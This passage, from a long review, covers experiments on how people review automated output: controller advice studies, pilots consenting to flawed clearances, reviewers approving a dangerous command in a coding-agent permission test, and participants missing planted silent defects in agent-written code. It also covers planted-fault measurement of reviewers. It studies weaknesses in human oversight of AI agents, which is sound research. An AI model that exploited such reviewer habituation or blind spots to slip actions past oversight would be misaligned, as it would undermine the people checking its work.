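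To test consistency, the researchers gave all fourteen the same conflict four times, hidden among other scenarios. Two aircraft approached each other at right angles, at the same speed and equally far from the crossing point, so neither was the obvious one to turn. The researchers then compared each person's four solutions by four criteria:

- the details of the first instruction, such as which aircraft it went to and whether it was a left or a right turn
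- whether the controller gave instructions to one aircraft or both
- which of the two aircraft ended up passing behind the other
- whether the controller steered the aircraft she had chosen in front of the other one or behind it

Ten of the fourteen controllers solved the conflict the same way all four times by at least one of these criteria, and everyone did so at least three times out of four. Three out of four is a generous test, because a person who tossed a coin to decide between going in front and going behind would pass it with a probability of 62.5 per cent. About nine of fourteen coin-tossers would count as consistent on that criterion alone, and *Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making Consistency and Consensus in Conflict Solution Performance* (Westin, Hilburn and Borst, 2015) counted eleven of its controllers. Six controllers made the same choice all four times, which is more convincing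 because fewer than two would be expected to do so by tossing a coin.

Controllers were much less consistent in the details. Only three of the fourteen chose the same aircraft, type of instruction and direction at least three times out of four, and only one did so every time. Eight controllers turned one aircraft first twice and the other first twice. Eight always stepped in within the same 15-second window, but for the other six the time of first intervention varied by 22 to 35 seconds in a two-minute scenario.

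Inconsistency could explain MUFASA's rejected replays, but only if controllers were very inconsistent. Suppose that a controller always accepts advice that matches what she would do now, and rejects other advice 43.4 per cent of the time, as she does with colleagues' solutions. To reject 25 per cent of her own old solutions, she would have to prefer a different solution about 58 per cent of the time (0.25 ÷ 0.434). The figure would be a little lower if some of her colleagues' solutions matched what she would do now. That much inconsistency seems possible, given how rarely the Swedish controllers repeated all the details of a solution.

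The follow-up also has some evidence on whether people can predict their own decisions. The researchers showed participants a picture of the conflict and asked how they would prefer to solve it. Four said they would send the first aircraft behind the second. Nobody explicitly proposed sending the second behind the first, although 34 per cent of the solutions in the simulator did this by turning the second aircraft right. However, people who rated themselves as more consistent did tend to be more consistent. Both results are weak evidence, because only fourteen people took part and they were answering questions about a still picture.

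The second explanation, source bias, is that people treat advice differently depending on whether they think it comes from a person or a machine. Research outside air traffic control is mixed on which source they favour. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. The two findings may be compatible, because *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) notes that most participants in the team's earlier experiments chose the algorithm when they knew nothing about its performance, and turned away from it after seeing it err.

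In the Swedish test, the researchers told the five experienced controllers in one session that a human controller had made the proposals, and in another that automation had. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 proposals. With so few rejections, the experiment could hardly have detected a bias. A technical fault also left the researchers with full data from only four of the five controllers. In a questionnaire, controllers rated the "human" solutions as slightly safer and more like their own, although the solutions were the same in both sessions. Two participants agreed that they had accepted advice they disagreed with, so acceptance may not always mean agreement.

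Source bias could not explain why controllers in MUFASA responded differently to their own solutions than to their colleagues', because they believed that both came from a machine. At most, it could have increased rejections of both.

To test the third explanation, the researchers gave the nine trainees two versions of the display. One showed the safe headings at the aircraft's current speed. The other showed them for all its possible speeds at once, making it easier to see which aircraft was causing a conflict. Trainees said the fuller version helped them understand the advice, but they accepted proposals equally often with both versions. Overall, they accepted 26 of 36 proposals.

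Westin and colleagues also say that the trainees' results replicate MUFASA's main finding, because the trainees accepted 77.8 per cent (14 of 18) of the proposals based on their own style and 66.7 per cent (12 of 18) of the others. That difference was far from statistically significant, so the result is consistent with the earlier finding but adds very little support for it.

### Whether the rejected advice was good

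The controllers in MUFASA rejected about a third of the proposals, even though every proposal would have kept the two aircraft apart. This could mean that the quality of an output doesn't determine whether a reviewer accepts it, but there are two other ways to read the result.

One possible explanation is that the situation had changed. The planned conflict was the same in both weeks, but controllers were also steering the surrounding traffic, so another aircraft may have been in a different place when the old solution reappeared. The controllers had also had more practice. Since the manual runs always came first, Westin can't rule out an effect of order. He suspects that some replays no longer matched the controller's style. One reason for his suspicion is that controllers rejected their own solutions faster than their colleagues', the opposite of what he had expected.

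Westin calls the proposals exact replays, but in the follow-up paper Westin and colleagues say that MUFASA mixed exact copies with averages of several solutions. Some of the proposals that controllers rejected may therefore have differed slightly from anything they had done themselves.

The other possible explanation is that she had an equally good alternative. The instructions encouraged controllers to look for one, and using it took only a few seconds in a simulator. But if equally good alternatives fully explained the inconsistency, controllers should have been more consistent when the positions of the aircraft favoured one solution. Westin later compared conflicts with and without a favoured solution across the experiments and found that controllers were no more consistent when there was one. This is evidence against the explanation but does not refute it, because the solution with the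 shortest detour may not be the one a controller considers best.

If the situation had changed, some of the old solutions may have become worse, and the controllers may have been right to reject them. That would weaken the argument that reviewers reject good output. But if several solutions were equally good, the argument still holds. Knowing that a proposal is good would not be enough to predict that a controller will accept it, because she may want one of the others.

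MUFASA therefore supports the claim that controllers often reject workable advice, but it does not show that they reject the best advice available. The 25 per cent figure compares a solution that a controller once devised with her later judgement of it. A cleaner test of whether reviewers disagree with themselves would ask the same person to judge the same proposal twice, in the same traffic.

### Personalised advice in the MAHALO simulations

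A later project, MAHALO, tested personalised advice on a larger and more experienced group. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues recruited 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed data from 32. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they received three kinds of advice on two of those conflicts. "Personal" advice followed the individual's own solutions, "group" advice followed the group's, and "optimal" advice came from an algorithm that did not use their preferences and was designed to keep aircraft apart with small detours.

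The group advice helps with a problem in MUFASA, which is that controllers may prefer personal advice only because it tends to contain the solutions everyone likes. If so, group advice should do about as well. Personal advice received significantly higher agreement ratings than group advice in only one of the four tests (two conflicts in each country).

Whether controllers favored personal advice over the algorithm's optimal advice varied between tests. In Sweden, controllers generally accepted personal advice unchanged but often altered the optimal advice. In one of the Italian tests, controllers agreed more with the optimal advice, and when the display gave the least information, they even rated it closer than the personal advice to their own way of working.

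Part of the reason may be that the personal advice was only loosely tailored to each controller. The researchers had planned to train a machine-learning model for each controller, but they had too little data. Instead, they worked out each person's habits from six solutions to the same conflict, and most controllers varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction and by how much.

The optimal advice also differed between the countries. The Italian version came early and aimed to keep the aircraft between six and eight nautical miles apart, while the Swedish version came much later and aimed for more than ten. Westin and colleagues found that controllers whose usual margin was close to the algorithm's tended to respond better to its advice. In one Italian test, with the most detailed display, the typical controller in this group left the planned distance unchanged, while the typical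 controller in the other group changed it by about 2.6 miles.

This pattern is suggestive but not conclusive. Seven measures, four tests and three versions of the display allowed 84 comparisons between the two groups. Eleven showed a significant difference, when chance alone would produce about four, and one of the eleven went against the pattern.

If the pattern is right, it changes what a "match" means. MUFASA's researchers compared solutions by aircraft, type of instruction and direction. But a controller may not care much which aircraft turns, as long as the two pass at a distance she is comfortable with. She could then find two proposals equally acceptable even though they look quite different, or prefer one of two that look nearly the same.

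Giving controllers more information about the advice did not raise acceptance overall. The fullest display added a written explanation, which included the distance the advice was meant to achieve. Controllers who preferred a different distance could then see the mismatch more easily, and they tended to respond less favourably. An explanation can help a reviewer find a reason to reject advice, which is useful if the advice is bad, but it may not increase acceptance as a designer might expect.

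Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, conclude from the two projects that personalisation makes advice more acceptable. That fits the Swedish results much better than the Italian ones. They also warn against building tools that only imitate the controller, since her usual solution may not be the best one. They prefer a tool that looks for the best solution, takes her preferences into account where it can, and explains any advice that goes against them.

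### What an option to modify changes

MUFASA's controllers could only accept or reject each proposal. Some of the 64 rejected replays may have differed by only a few degrees from what the controller wanted, but the record of acceptances and rejections does not show which ones.

MAHALO's controllers had more choices. They could accept the advice, adjust the heading by a few degrees, turn the same aircraft the other way, or change its altitude. Only the Swedish group could reject the advice outright and work with the other aircraft. Many responses to less popular advice were small heading adjustments. The results are therefore hard to compare with MUFASA's, where a controller with the same small objection could have rejected the advice.

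The best-known experiments on letting people modify automated output come from forecasting. In the first of three studies, Dietvorst and colleagues asked 288 people to predict how well twenty school students had done in a mathematics test. Participants could earn up to five dollars for accuracy. They knew that a statistical model was available and that its predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. One group had to use either the model's forecasts unchanged or only their own. A second group could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to ten percentiles, and a third could change ten of the twenty forecasts as much as they liked. A fourth group saw all the model's forecasts and could use them however they wished.

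People were considerably more likely to choose the model if they could modify its forecasts, and their predictions were more accurate as a result. Earlier research had found that people's adjustments often make an algorithm's forecasts worse, but people who refuse to use the model rely on their own forecasts, which are usually worse still. In the second study, the amount of adjustment allowed made relatively little difference, so people seemed to want some control rather than a lot of it. In the third, those who could modify the forecasts were more satisfied and more likely to choose the model again.

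People seem to want control over advice from other people as well as from machines. In a supplementary experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people also preferred using another participant's forecasts when they could modify them. This fits one of Westin's suggestions about MUFASA, that the controllers may have been resisting advice in general and not just advice from automation.

But these experiments are only indirect evidence about reviewing. Participants in the first three groups decided whether to use the model before seeing any of its twenty forecasts, whereas a reviewer decides on each output after seeing it. The participants, who were 22 years old on average, also had much less at stake than a controller with real aircraft. In MAHALO, professionals did review one proposal at a time, and Cocchioni and colleagues report that these professionals generally liked being able to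 change the advice. The researchers believe this ability is worth the slight loss when a controller makes an optimal solution worse, but that is their judgement, not a result of the experiment.

Letting reviewers modify outputs can make their decisions harder to predict while reducing their manual work. For example, a reviewer who can only accept or reject might accept 75 of 100 outputs and spend two minutes of manual work on each rejection. The entropy of her decisions is 0.81 bits, and the rejections take 50 minutes. She then gets a button for small changes, which take ten seconds each, and uses it for 15 outputs that she would have rejected and 15 that she would have accepted with reservations. She now accepts 60, modifies 30 and rejects 10. The entropy rises to 1.30 bits, but the changes and rejections together take only 25 minutes.

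## Experiments on whether reviewers understand what they approve

Each proposal in those experiments was a turn or a change of speed for one aircraft, so the controllers could easily see what it meant. Much automated output is harder to read, and a reviewer may approve it without realising what it will do. An experimenter can test for this by hiding a fault in the output and seeing whether the reviewer stops it. Reviewers often let the fault through, even when they feel sure they have checked.

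### Pilots who consented without knowing to what

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested whether pilots notice problems with automated actions before consenting to them. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while responding to clearances (instructions from air traffic control). Each descent contained a different hidden conflict, and a pilot who noticed it could refuse the clearance or stop the automation from carrying it out. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation proceed, especially under time pressure. In an earlier study, *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness*, Hahn and Hansman (1992) similarly sent pilots unacceptable clearances and measured whether they spotted the error.

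In some of the descents, the clearance itself was wrong. *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) gives the example of an impossible clearance to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. Other clearances broke a restriction that applied to the flight. In the remaining descents, the clearance was fine, but the automation did less than the pilot expected, did more, or carried out the clearance in an undesirable way. Pilots were particularly poor at detecting these problems with the implementation, and were most likely to miss them when the automation did more than they expected.

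Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, gives the example of a runway change. When a pilot enters a new landing runway, the 757's flight management computer deletes the altitude restrictions already stored for the descent, because a new runway often means landing from the opposite direction, which would make the old restrictions wrong. But if air traffic control has only moved the flight to a parallel runway, the restrictions still apply and the controller expects the pilot to meet them. Pilots often don't realise that the computer has deleted them.

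A pilot can check a goal by comparing the clearance with things she already knows, such as her altitude, but to check the implementation she has to work out what the computer should do and then compare that with what it did. Olson reports that pilots in automated cockpits tend to look only at the indications they expect to change. After entering a new runway into the computer, the pilot checks that it appears on the display. This check would reveal that the computer had done less than she expected, but not that it had also removed a restriction. Everything she looks at is correct, so nothing prompts her to look for the missing restriction.

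Olson and Sarter also blame the automation's feedback. Their experiment compared graphic and text displays, and the pilots had difficulty partly because the screen was hard to read. According to Olson, nearly 25 per cent of the pilots who opened the page with the evidence of one error still missed it, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. A log showing that a reviewer opened the right page is therefore fairly weak evidence that she understood it.

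More automation made even a wrong goal harder to notice. Some pilots had a system that loaded clearances directly into the flight computer and the autopilot's control panel. These pilots knew less about the current state of the aircraft and were less likely to notice the impossible descent. When the aircraft unexpectedly began to climb, some reacted late or tried to fix an autopilot they wrongly thought was faulty. Presumably, entering an altitude by hand gives a pilot a reason to look at the current one.

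Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on the aircraft were less likely than those with either fewer or more hours to notice when the automated data link behaved inappropriately. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their training but had not yet flown enough to make up for it.

Some of these failures may be automation bias, which means following the machine without checking. Olson describes an experiment by Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) in which pilots often followed risky route suggestions from a planning aid that did not account for where bad weather was heading. But Olson's explanation is that people can't judge a suggestion properly if the reasoning behind it is too complicated to follow, which is different from not bothering to check.

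Automation bias also fits poorly with one result in Olson's doctoral dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), which appears to cover the same 757 experiment. High trust in air traffic control made detection worse, as one would expect, but so did low trust in the automation. If excessive trust in the automation were the main problem, the pilots who distrusted it should have caught more. Perhaps they used it less and so had a poorer idea of what it would do, but that is a guess.

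A second reviewer may not help much either. Olson cites research by Mosier and Skitka (1998) as showing that the second crew member catches relatively few errors, because both pilots understand the situation in much the same way. If neither knows that changing the runway deletes the restrictions, both will approve the change.

### Stepping in too early or too late

Olson and Sarter's pilots knew when they had a decision to make, but under management by exception nobody asks for the reviewer's approval, so she also has to work out whether there is anything to decide. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied this problem in "free flight", a system that aviation planners were proposing in the 1990s but that did not exist. Pilots would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft, and controllers would step in only when something went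 wrong.

Since nobody could observe controllers doing this job, Dekker and Woods invented incidents that might happen in it and asked working professionals to resolve them. For the incident they describe most fully, four controllers with an average of almost 14 years' experience worked with a pilot and a flight dispatcher. The researchers gave the group mock pages from future handbooks, showed them a still picture of a future radar screen, and briefed them as if they were taking over a shift. The group then discussed the problem and drew possible aircraft movements on the picture, with no strict time limit.

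The incident involved two crossing streams of traffic and one aircraft that had lost its radio. Its altitude reporting had also failed, just after it started to climb from 33,000 feet. Nobody could be sure how high it was, or whether it would land at the nearest suitable airport or continue to its home base, where its airline had maintenance facilities.

The group considered a series of interventions, each weaker than the one before. One controller wanted to control all the incoming aircraft and keep them five miles apart, but others objected that this would be "a mad scramble" and might need twice the necessary space. They could have asked every pilot to announce each manoeuvre in advance, but a busy controller could not have kept up with the messages. Controlling only the aircraft at the front would have left them mixed with others still choosing their own paths. A general warning would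 have been of little use because the controllers didn't know what the silent aircraft was going to do. Eventually one controller asked whether they had to do anything, and another suggested that the incoming pilots would have a better view on their own collision-avoidance displays. That was not very reassuring, because such displays rely on the other aircraft reporting its altitude.

Dekker and Woods conclude that whether the controller intervenes depends on what she can still do, which depends on when she decides. If she acts early, she doesn't know which aircraft the problem will affect, so she has to restrict many of them without being able to justify it. If she waits until she knows, she may have too little time to act.

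Suppose that the danger is six minutes away and the controller needs half a minute to instruct each aircraft. At the start, twelve aircraft might be affected, and instructing them all would take the full six minutes. Halfway through, seven are still in doubt, so she needs three and a half minutes and has three. After five minutes, she knows that only three are affected, but she needs a minute and a half and has one minute left. These numbers are unfavourable, but with them she has enough time only if she starts immediately.

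An automatic alarm doesn't remove the dilemma, because somebody still has to choose the threshold at which it sounds. If the threshold is low, the controller gets warnings about situations the pilots would have sorted out themselves, and if it is high, she takes over when the situation is already getting worse. Dekker and Woods would prefer the machine to report continuously on how much it is having to do to keep things under control, so that the controller can look into the difficulty before she has to take over.

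Experience may not solve the problem either. After intervening almost too late to prevent a disaster, a controller will probably intervene earlier next time. But intervening early prevents her from finding out whether there would have been a problem. If nothing happens, she may gradually go back to waiting, until another close call.

The evidence for this dilemma is mostly a discussion among six people with no time limit. Dekker and Woods say that their other invented incidents, including thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure, confirmed the pattern. Their claim that training could not remove the dilemma is an argument rather than a result. There is some support from real automation in a 1976 report they cite by the European Coal and Steel Community, which describes newly automated steelmaking where supervisors often let problems grow because they didn't know how stepping in would interfere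 with the machine's own corrections.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

A coding agent can ask for permission before each command it runs, which is management by consent on a much smaller scale. A programmer may answer dozens of these requests in a session, nearly all of them harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people notice the harmful ones.

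Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) stopped the command. The share was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

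This drop looks like habituation, in which people respond less and less to a signal that has always proved harmless. But habituation during the session can explain only some of the failures, since about 83 per cent of testers approved the command even when it came early. They may have already had the habit, since Claude Code's real users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the drop is a difference between groups of people rather than a change in the same people over time. Unless the timing was random, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been those who clicked fastest from the start.

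The 13.6 per cent figure may be a poor estimate for programmers at work. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the result to support replacing permission requests with an automatic check. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a destructive command could not have destroyed their own files, so approving without reading may have been sensible. On the other hand, the testers may have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them, and real commands are often less obviously dangerous.

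Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so readers can't tell how far the testers were recognising danger and how far they were just being cautious. Late in a session, 5 per cent of testers stopped the dangerous command. If testers also refused 5 per cent of harmless commands at that stage, they were not detecting danger at all.

The results show how little a person might add to the automatic check. The check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, and the testers stopped only six of the 116 it missed. They would have stopped about 16 if their failures had been unrelated to the check's, so the commands it missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too. If the testers had reviewed everything the check allowed and behaved the same way, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

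### Reviewers who checked and were still wrong

Many of Anthropic's testers probably didn't read the command. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied people who had more reason to look, because they had to hand over finished code. Thirty-six participants, all with at least basic Python, each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that made the supplied tests fail in two, and contained a silent defect in the other two, meaning the code was wrong but passed the tests. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functionality.

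One task was to calculate a customer's balance from approved, refunded and cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this error, but anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would see that the balance was not zero.

Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 attempts with usable results at tasks with silent defects. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. Using these ratings to decide which code needs another look would be hardly better than choosing at random.

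Dissanayake and colleagues traced what participants did in each case from their messages to the agent, the tests they ran, their edits and, where necessary, video from their smart glasses. The 43 failures break down as follows.

| What the participant did | Defects left in the code |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied tests alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its work | 23 |
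| Checked a particular risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

Only the six in the first row did nothing beyond the required tests, which is the clearest case of automation bias. The 23 in the second row are harder to classify, because someone who asks the agent to check its own code has done some checking but still depends on the agent. In the other 14 cases, the participant searched for specific problems but looked in the wrong place, misread the result or could not repair the code. Telling people to be more careful might help the first six but would probably do little for the rest.

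Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Part of this difference may be time spent repairing the code. Those who fixed the defect also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for those who did not), which suggests that they were reading or thinking. Software that used typing as a measure of attention would therefore rate them as less attentive than those who did not fix it. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably predict who would find a defect.

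Programming skill seemed to matter more than familiarity with coding agents. The six beginners fixed 17 per cent of silent defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39 per cent and the seven advanced programmers 57 per cent. People who had used agents more did no better. The defect itself mattered even more, with the share fixed ranging from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on the billing task. The overall figure of 39 per cent therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose and is not a general success rate for people who review code.

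The stakes were low here too, and one participant gave that as the reason for not putting in more effort. But low stakes don't easily explain the high confidence, because participants who decided the task wasn't worth a careful check could have said they were unsure of the result. Dissanayake and colleagues also cite Kaufman and colleagues (2026), who found that programmers are poor and overconfident judges of assertions written by language models.

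Programmers seem to know about this danger in general. *Hedwig* (2026), a paper about overseeing coding agents, surveyed 21 experienced users, and 13 named subtle bugs that pass review as a leading concern. The danger is harder to recognise while it is happening. Before their main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, and several had realised they weren't checking properly only after something went wrong. One noticed when an AI system cited an article that did not exist.

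### Feedback, explanations and planted faults

Participants in the 36-person experiment saw their results after the first three tasks. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects before this feedback and 18 of 35 after it. They checked beyond the supplied tests in about 92 per cent of cases in the first round and 91 per cent in the second, but they recognised the defect in 31 per cent of cases in the first round and 54 per cent in the second. One participant had expected to pass all three tasks, failed one, and concluded that the questions might contain traps.

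This is fairly good evidence that reviewers can improve, but it doesn't show that the feedback was responsible. Everyone received it, so there was no comparison group, and everyone had also practiced on three tasks by then. After the feedback, average confidence on tasks with silent defects fell only from 4.17 to 4.09, a difference that could easily be chance.

An obvious failure may also make people more alert, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task whose tests had failed, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive. Across all tasks, participants fixed about 40 per cent of silent defects whether the obvious failure came before or after them.

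These results bear on the common proposal to plant known faults in real work and see whether reviewers catch them. Planted faults can measure how well people review, and they may also keep people alert. If a reviewer knows that one output in twenty contains a planted fault, she has reason to check more often than the tool's own error rate would justify. She then catches more real errors but spends more time on sound outputs. The improvement between the two rounds is consistent with this effect, but a proper test would have to compare reviewers who received planted faults with reviewers who did not.

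As a measurement, planted faults have a weakness that Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out formally. Let *b* be the probability that the machine makes an error on a given task, and *t* the probability that the reviewer misses it. The average share of tasks with an error that gets through is:

*P(escape) = average b × average t + covariance of b and t*

The covariance is positive if the machine tends to make errors on the same tasks where the reviewer tends to miss them. Suppose half of the tasks are easy and half are hard. On easy tasks, the machine errs 2 per cent of the time and the reviewer misses 20 per cent of errors. On hard tasks, the figures are 18 and 80 per cent. On average, the machine errs on 10 per cent of tasks, and the reviewer misses half of the faults planted evenly across easy and hard tasks. Multiplying these averages gives an estimate that errors will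 get through on 5 per cent of tasks. The real figure is 7.4 per cent, because most of the machine's errors are on the hard tasks, where the reviewer is more likely to miss them.

Ghanem proposes dividing the actual escape rate by the rate that independence would predict, which gives about 1.5 in this example. Dividing the reviewer's miss rate for the machine's own errors by her miss rate for planted ones gives the same ratio. If the ratio is well above 1, a test with planted faults overstates how well she catches the machine's errors. The range from 8 to 75 per cent among Dissanayake and colleagues' tasks shows how much might depend on the choice of faults.

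Ghanem also argues that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming her own view is more likely to overlook what the machine overlooked, so their errors are no longer independent. Ghanem doesn't test this experimentally, but it fits the earlier finding of Dzindolet and colleagues that students who saw a computer's answer first were often misled by its mistakes.

Dissanayake and colleagues cite trials by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) and by de Jong and colleagues (2025) of "cognitive forcing", which pushes people to think about a problem themselves before or while they receive a machine's help. The 2025 trial used partial explanations, which leave some of the reasoning to the person. Both teams report that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI. Less overreliance does not by itself show better review, because a reviewer who had merely become more cautious would also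 reject more good output.

Making a full judgement first can also take so long that the agent saves no time, as when a programmer has to write the code herself before looking at the agent's version. She could instead write down one or two results that correct code must produce. On the billing task, noting that a charge and an equal refund should leave a balance of zero would have given her the decisive test before she saw any code. One participant did something similar on another task, noticing that the supplied example didn't test whether the code treated capital and small letters alike. The participant tested this, and the code failed.

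Whether an explanation helps probably depends on what it explains. In the MAHALO simulations, fuller explanations helped controllers notice when advice did not suit them, but did not raise overall acceptance. Olson recommends that automation should show why it is doing something as well as what it is doing, and use colour or sound to draw attention to changes. The pilot changing runways already expects the new runway to be active, so confirming this would be useless. She needs to be told that her altitude restrictions have gone. Similarly, an agent's summary of what its billing code is *meant* to do could make the code more convincing without exposing the missing refunds.

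### Why poor understanding makes approval predictable

A reviewer who doesn't understand an output cannot respond to what is wrong with it, so her decision depends on other things, such as habit or whether the tests passed. This can make the decision very easy to predict. Early in Anthropic's sessions, testers approved the dangerous command about 83 per cent of the time. After 50 or more requests, they approved it about 95 per cent of the time, and the entropy of the decision had fallen from about 0.66 to 0.29 bits. Someone who always guessed approval would have been right just as often, without reading the command.

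Dekker and Woods's controllers, by contrast, examined the problem closely and understood the drawbacks of every option, yet they could not agree on when to intervene, how many aircraft to control or how much authority to take from the pilots. It would have been hard to predict what any of them would do alone. The predictability of reviewers' decisions is therefore not a reliable sign of how well they review.

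Approval rates are a poor measure of understanding when dangerous outputs are rare. Suppose two programmers each review 1,000 commands, of which 20 are dangerous, and both refuse 2 per cent of the harmless ones. The careful programmer stops 18 of the dangerous commands, and the other, who approves out of habit, stops one. The first approves about 96 per cent of all commands and the second about 98 per cent, so a colleague who always guesses "approve" will be right nearly every time about both.

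Seeing which commands are dangerous helps the colleague predict only the careful programmer. He should guess "refuse" for those 20 commands, which raises his accuracy from about 96 to 98 per cent. For the habitual programmer, his best guess is still "approve" every time, because the content of a command makes almost no difference to what she does. Planting 20 commands would probably show him within an afternoon which kind of reviewer he is dealing with, while counting approvals would take much longer.

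Predicting that a reviewer will approve something is also different from predicting that it will work. In the 36-person experiment, participants could move on once the tests passed and they were satisfied, so an observer who saw the tests pass could reasonably expect them to hand over the code. But the observer would have been wrong to expect the code to be correct, and asking participants how confident they were would not have helped much.

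## Experiments comparing levels of automation

The experiments described so far mostly kept the level of automation fixed and observed what reviewers did. Other experiments vary the level, so that some people do a task by hand while others get a little help or a lot. These can help show whether the middle levels, where a machine proposes and a person decides, have greater drawbacks than either extreme, though the answer depends on which drawback is considered. In the laboratory, more automation usually improves routine work and often lowers workload, but it can leave people less able to take over when the machine fails. Very few of these experiments timed the decision to accept or reject.

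### Routine work and recovery

Kaber, Onal and Endsley (2000) made the main experimental case for intermediate levels of automation in *Design of Automation for Telerobots*. People worked with a simulated telerobot, a remotely controlled robot, to handle nuclear materials at several levels of automation, and had to cope when the automation failed. The researchers measured performance, workload and situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Higher levels improved normal performance and lowered workload, but people recovered best from failures after working at the lower and intermediate levels. The usual explanation is that someone who still makes some of the decisions has less to catch up on when the automation fails.

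Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, looked more closely at where the trouble with recovery begins. They asked 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, which could develop nine different faults, such as a leaking valve. When an alarm went off, the student had to find the cause and order the right repair, while also recording the carbon dioxide level every minute. One group did all this by hand. Each of the other groups had an aid that did one of the following:

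- diagnosed the fault and left the rest to the student
- diagnosed the fault and listed the actions to take
- diagnosed the fault, listed the actions, and carried them out if the student confirmed

Students with an aid did better on both tasks and reported less workload than those without one, though the size of the benefit depended on the aid. Only those with the third aid, which used management by consent, had trouble returning to manual control, even though they still approved every repair. Approving a list of actions apparently prepared students less well for manual work than carrying out the actions themselves.

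This affects how long it takes to deal with a rejected output, because the reviewer then has to do the task by hand. In the earlier example of a ten-minute task, the better tool brought the average down to 6.2 minutes. If a reviewer gets out of practice and now needs 15 minutes by hand, the average rises to 7.2 minutes. The increase is small because she rejects only one output in five. If the tool breaks down for a day, she has to do every task by hand, and each takes five minutes longer than it did when she was in practice.

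The students' willingness to follow a wrong diagnosis did not depend on which aid they had. To check a diagnosis, a student usually had to click to open two to four readings, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds, so the researchers could see who had checked properly. Manzey and colleagues cite two earlier studies of much the same task, in which 21 per cent and 75 per cent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Most of those who did so had not looked at every reading they needed. The two figures are too far apart for either to be a safe base rate for a new group of people.

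Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment to see how this behaviour develops. The aid's failures affected people more strongly than its successes did, so a reviewer's response to the next output may depend heavily on whether she has recently seen the tool fail. Some people followed a wrong diagnosis even after looking at readings that contradicted it, either because they discounted the readings or because they looked without taking them in.

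In an experiment that Manzey and colleagues describe, Lorenz and colleagues (2002) compared an aid that recommended actions with one that carried them out unless the person vetoed them, which is called management by exception. People with the second aid spent more time checking its diagnoses and coped better when the automation failed completely, perhaps because the prospect of the machine acting on a mistake made them more careful. But the veto period was fixed, so the two groups worked under different time pressure, and the participants also improved a good deal with practice. The result is therefore hard to interpret, though it counts against assuming that checking declines steadily as automation increases.

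*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control, partial automation and full automation in a flight experiment. Under partial automation, a computer found and identified a target, while the pilot controlled the release of the weapon. Pilots made the largest tracking errors under manual control, and they responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. However, the speed of a monitoring response does not measure how long the pilot needed to decide about the weapon.

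The evidence on workload is less consistent outside these laboratory tasks. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some earlier studies found lower workload in partly automated cars than in manual driving, while others found about the same. A driver who no longer steers still has to watch the road and the automation, so the effort of monitoring may replace the effort of steering.

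### Eighteen experiments combined

Individual experiments of this kind are small and often have conflicting results, so Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 of them in a meta-analysis. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A higher degree means that the machine does more within a stage of the task or takes over later stages as well.

Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by level of automation and by result, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means that every step up in automation went with a higher result, −1 means the reverse, and 0 means no consistent trend. The researchers treated conditions that did not differ significantly as ties.

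| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
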